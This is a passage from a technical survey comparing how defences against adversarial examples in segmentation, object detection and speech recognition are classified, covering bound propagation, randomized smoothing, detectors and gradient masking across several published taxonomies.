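One formal method, used in the AI2 system, tracks a whole range of inputs through the network. In the simplest version, each value has a lower and an upper limit. If an input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, a unit that doubles it and subtracts 1 must produce a value between −0.2 and 0.2. If the unit then replaces negative values with zero, the range becomes 0 to 0.2. If the predicted class's lowest possible score at the end of the network is above the highest possible score of every other class, the prediction is proven to hold for every input in the range.

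The ranges can become much too wide because this simple version ignores how values depend on each other. Suppose two units both copy an input between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next unit subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always zero, but the calculated range is −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors can build up across layers until the proof fails even for a robust network. Another tool, Reluplex, instead passes the network to a program that solves systems of logical and arithmetic constraints, but it handles only small networks.

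Vassilev and colleagues state that training on stronger attacks makes models more resilient. The evidence from segmentation is less clear, since Song and colleagues found that training on SegPGD or CosPGD examples made models no more robust than training on PGD examples.

According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent work has shown that detecting adversarial examples is as difficult as building a defence. A perfect detector could also be used to correct attacks. Suppose a system accepts every clean image, and either flags or correctly labels any image within a distance ε of a clean one. If an attacker changes a clean image by at most ε/2, the defender can search all images within ε/2 of the altered one until the system accepts one. The search will succeed because the clean image is among them. Every image searched is within ε of the clean one, so the accepted image has the right label.

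Nobody could carry out this search on a large image, so the argument doesn't provide a practical defence. It does suggest that a detector that withstands every attack within its budget will be hard to build. A detector that catches only published attacks can be much easier to build, as the early results with segmentation crops and half-recordings showed.

### The defences compared

The table sorts defences for segmentation, detection and speech by what they do. It also includes MRCert, which defends image classifiers against patch attacks. "Around the model" means the defence both changes the input and combines several outputs.

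| Defence | When it acts | What it changes | What it returns | Proof | Task tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Training | Weights | The model's usual output | No | Segmentation, detection, speech |
| RobustDet | Training and use | Filters, mixed for each image | Boxes | No | Detection |
| LipSSD | Training | Layers | Boxes | No | Detection |
| Lipschitz version of DeepLabV3 | Training | Layers | Labels and a limit on how many can change | Yes | Segmentation |
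| MP3 compression | Before the model | Recording | Transcript | No | Speech |
| AudioPure | Before the model | Recording | Spoken digit | No | Speech |
| SAC and PAD | Before the model | Suspected patch | Boxes | No | Detection |
| Crop check | After the model | Nothing | Alarm | No | Segmentation |
| Half-recording check | After the model | Nothing | Alarm | No | Speech |
| WaveGuard | After the model | A second copy of the recording | Alarm | No | Speech |
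| Nakka and Salzmann's detector | While the model runs | Nothing | Alarm and suspect pixels | No | Segmentation |
| SegCertify | Training and around the model | Weights, input noise, vote | A label or an abstention for each pixel | Yes | Segmentation |
| Median smoothing | Around the model | Input noise, denoiser, median | Boxes and limits on their position | Yes | Detection |
| Noise training with ROVER | Training and around the model | Weights, input noise, vote | Transcript | No | Speech |
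| DetectorGuard | Alongside the model | Nothing | Boxes or an alarm | For hidden objects | Detection |
| ObjectSeeker | Around the model | Masks on copies of the image | Boxes | For hidden objects | Detection |
| MRCert | Around the model | Masks on copies of the image | A label, sometimes certified | Yes | Image classification |

Serban and colleagues say that defences by design need more resources than guards because developers have to retrain the model. That is true before release, but guards can need more once the system is in use. LipSSD, a defence by design, runs at the speed of an ordinary detector after training, while AudioPure, a guard, makes a speech model about ten times slower on every recording. A service that processes millions of recordings could therefore use fewer resources by retraining its model once than by cleaning every input.

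### Defences that belong in several groups

Randomized smoothing is hard to place in any of the schemes except NIST's, where it has its own class. SegCertify, for example, combines training on noisy images, noise in the input and a vote. Akhtar and Mian would put the first two under training or input, but the vote doesn't fit their scheme because it doesn't change the training, the input or the network, and it isn't an external model.

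Serban and colleagues treat every certified defence as a defence by design. Their seven examples use formal verification or similar methods, which analyse the network itself. Median smoothing, however, is added around an existing detector without retraining it and provides a proof of robustness, so it is both a guard and a certified defence.

*Wild Patterns* classifies randomising a model's output as security by obscurity, which hides information from attackers. Randomized smoothing doesn't depend on secrecy, because its proof of robustness holds even if the attacker knows the model, the amount of noise and the voting rule.

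The taxonomy by Machado and colleagues has no group for defences with proofs. The defence in their table most similar to smoothing is by Cao and Gong, and it returns the class that fills most of a small cube around the input. This amounts to a vote among nearby inputs, but it has no certified radius. Machado and colleagues classify it as a proximity measure and list a later attack that defeated it. If they added smoothing to the same group, their taxonomy wouldn't show that smoothing has a proof and Cao and Gong's defence doesn't.

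Purification, as in AudioPure, changes the input but needs a separate trained model. Akhtar and Mian class JPEG compression as a change to training or input, and a generative network that repairs images as an add-on. Under their scheme, MP3 compression and AudioPure would belong in different groups, although both clean a recording before it reaches the recogniser. Serban and colleagues would call both input transformations, which makes them easier to compare.

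MagNet, a defence for image classifiers, detects and rejects images that are far from its clean training images and repairs those that are close. Akhtar and Mian list it as detection only, and Serban and colleagues list it as a detector. Machado and colleagues classify it as reactive but include preprocessing among its approaches, so their scheme also covers the repair.

Taxonomies disagree about detectors that read a model's internal features. Serban and colleagues count one such detector, a small network that reads the classifier's inner layers, as a guard. They define guards as acting before an input reaches the model, but this detector can run only after the classifier has processed the image. Akhtar and Mian classify the same detector as a network change. The crop and half-recording checks also run the model first, but they use only its outputs, so a defender can add them without access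 to the weights.

### Gradient masking is better treated as a test result

Machado and colleagues list gradient masking as an approach to defence and place adversarial training under it. They describe such defences as smoothing the model's gradients, sometimes unintentionally, which makes it harder for attackers to find a useful direction. Akhtar and Mian also have a heading for gradient regularisation and masking. Biggio and Roli classify masking as security by obscurity and say attackers can easily bypass it with a substitute model. Vassilev and colleagues cite the method that Athalye and colleagues used to bypass it.

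The disagreement arises partly because a small gradient can have two causes. Suppose a model chooses class A when its score is positive and class B when it is negative, and the score starts at 1. In one model, the score falls steadily by 1 for each unit of change in the input, so the attacker has to change the input by more than 1 to flip the class. In another, the score stays at 1 until the input has changed by 0.1, then drops to −1. The second model's gradient is zero before the drop, smaller than the first model's, but a change of just over 0.1 flips its class.

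Adversarial training aims to produce a model like the first. Machado and colleagues call PGD training the most promising defence at the time of their survey, and report that it resisted various white-box and black-box attacks. If it only hid the gradients, attacks built on substitute models should have defeated it, as they explain for other masking defences. The gradient-masking label is also a poor guide to which defences fail. By the same count, later attacks had got past 6 of the 17 defences listed under it, or about 35%, compared with 43% of the whole table. The six include PGD training, which a footnote still describes as state of the art.

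A defender should therefore test for gradient masking in any group of defences. Treating it as a type of defence and rejecting the whole group would also mean rejecting adversarial training, one of the three classes that NIST considers resilient.

### Which scheme helps whom

A company that uses a speech recogniser through another company's service can't change the weights, so it can use the split between guards and defences by design to quickly see which defences it could add. Akhtar and Mian's division into complete and detection-only defences is more useful to the designer of a voice assistant, who can decide whether the assistant should ask the speaker to repeat a command when a defence detects an attack.

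The scheme in *Wild Patterns* is more useful to a security team that will maintain a system for years, because it includes monitoring and retraining after release. A buyer who wants to check a supplier's claims could start with NIST's short list and its limits. But none of the list's three classes covers the masking proofs against patches, so it is a poor guide for someone mainly worried about printed patterns.

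Researchers who want to test a new defence need to know which defences have already failed. The table by Machado and colleagues names the attacks that defeated each older defence, though it stops in 2020. The 2025 survey links defences to attacks and datasets, so it also helps engineers find methods tested on a similar task. Neither source replaces testing the finished system with an adaptive attack.

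### What these schemes miss about pixels, boxes and transcripts

A classifier under attack gives the right label, the wrong label or no answer, so Machado and colleagues define a robust model as one that classifies an adversarial image correctly. A segmentation model labels each pixel, so it can be right about the road and wrong about a pedestrian. SegCertify can certify 90% of the pixels and abstain on the rest, which means it fits neither the "complete defence" nor the "detection only" category. To judge such a result, a user needs to know which classes the abstentions affect, because the certified pixels may be of little use to a car if the model abstains on every pedestrian.

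A taxonomy of defences for detectors should list which failure each one prevents. DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker protect against hidden objects but not against false or inaccurate boxes. Median smoothing limits how far a box can move, a limit that has no equivalent for a single class label. A system that counts cars may need only one box per car, but a robot that picks up objects also needs the edges of the box to be in the right place.

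Transcription errors can produce the same word error rate but differ in how much they matter. Changing "turn the light off" to either "turn that light off" or "turn the light on" gives a word error rate of 25%, but the first change leaves the command clear and the second reverses it. A taxonomy for speech defences would need to separate those that keep most words right from those that protect a particular command. It should also classify defences by whether they need the whole recording, because those that do can't protect live captions until the speaker has finished.

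Many detectors and speech recognisers also process the network's scores, using non-maximum suppression (NMS) or a text decoder. Defenders can change these steps without altering the input or the weights. For example, Carlini and Wagner's quieter recordings often failed against a beam-search decoder. Akhtar and Mian's three groups don't obviously cover such a change, probably because a classifier usually just picks the class with the highest score.

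Some attacks on speed also take effect in the final steps. Vassilev and colleagues list energy and latency attacks under availability, separately from evasion, although the attacker may use the same kind of perturbed image for both. Limiting the number of boxes that enter NMS reduces the delay but doesn't make the boxes correct. If the most confident boxes are all false, the limit may also remove the boxes around real objects.
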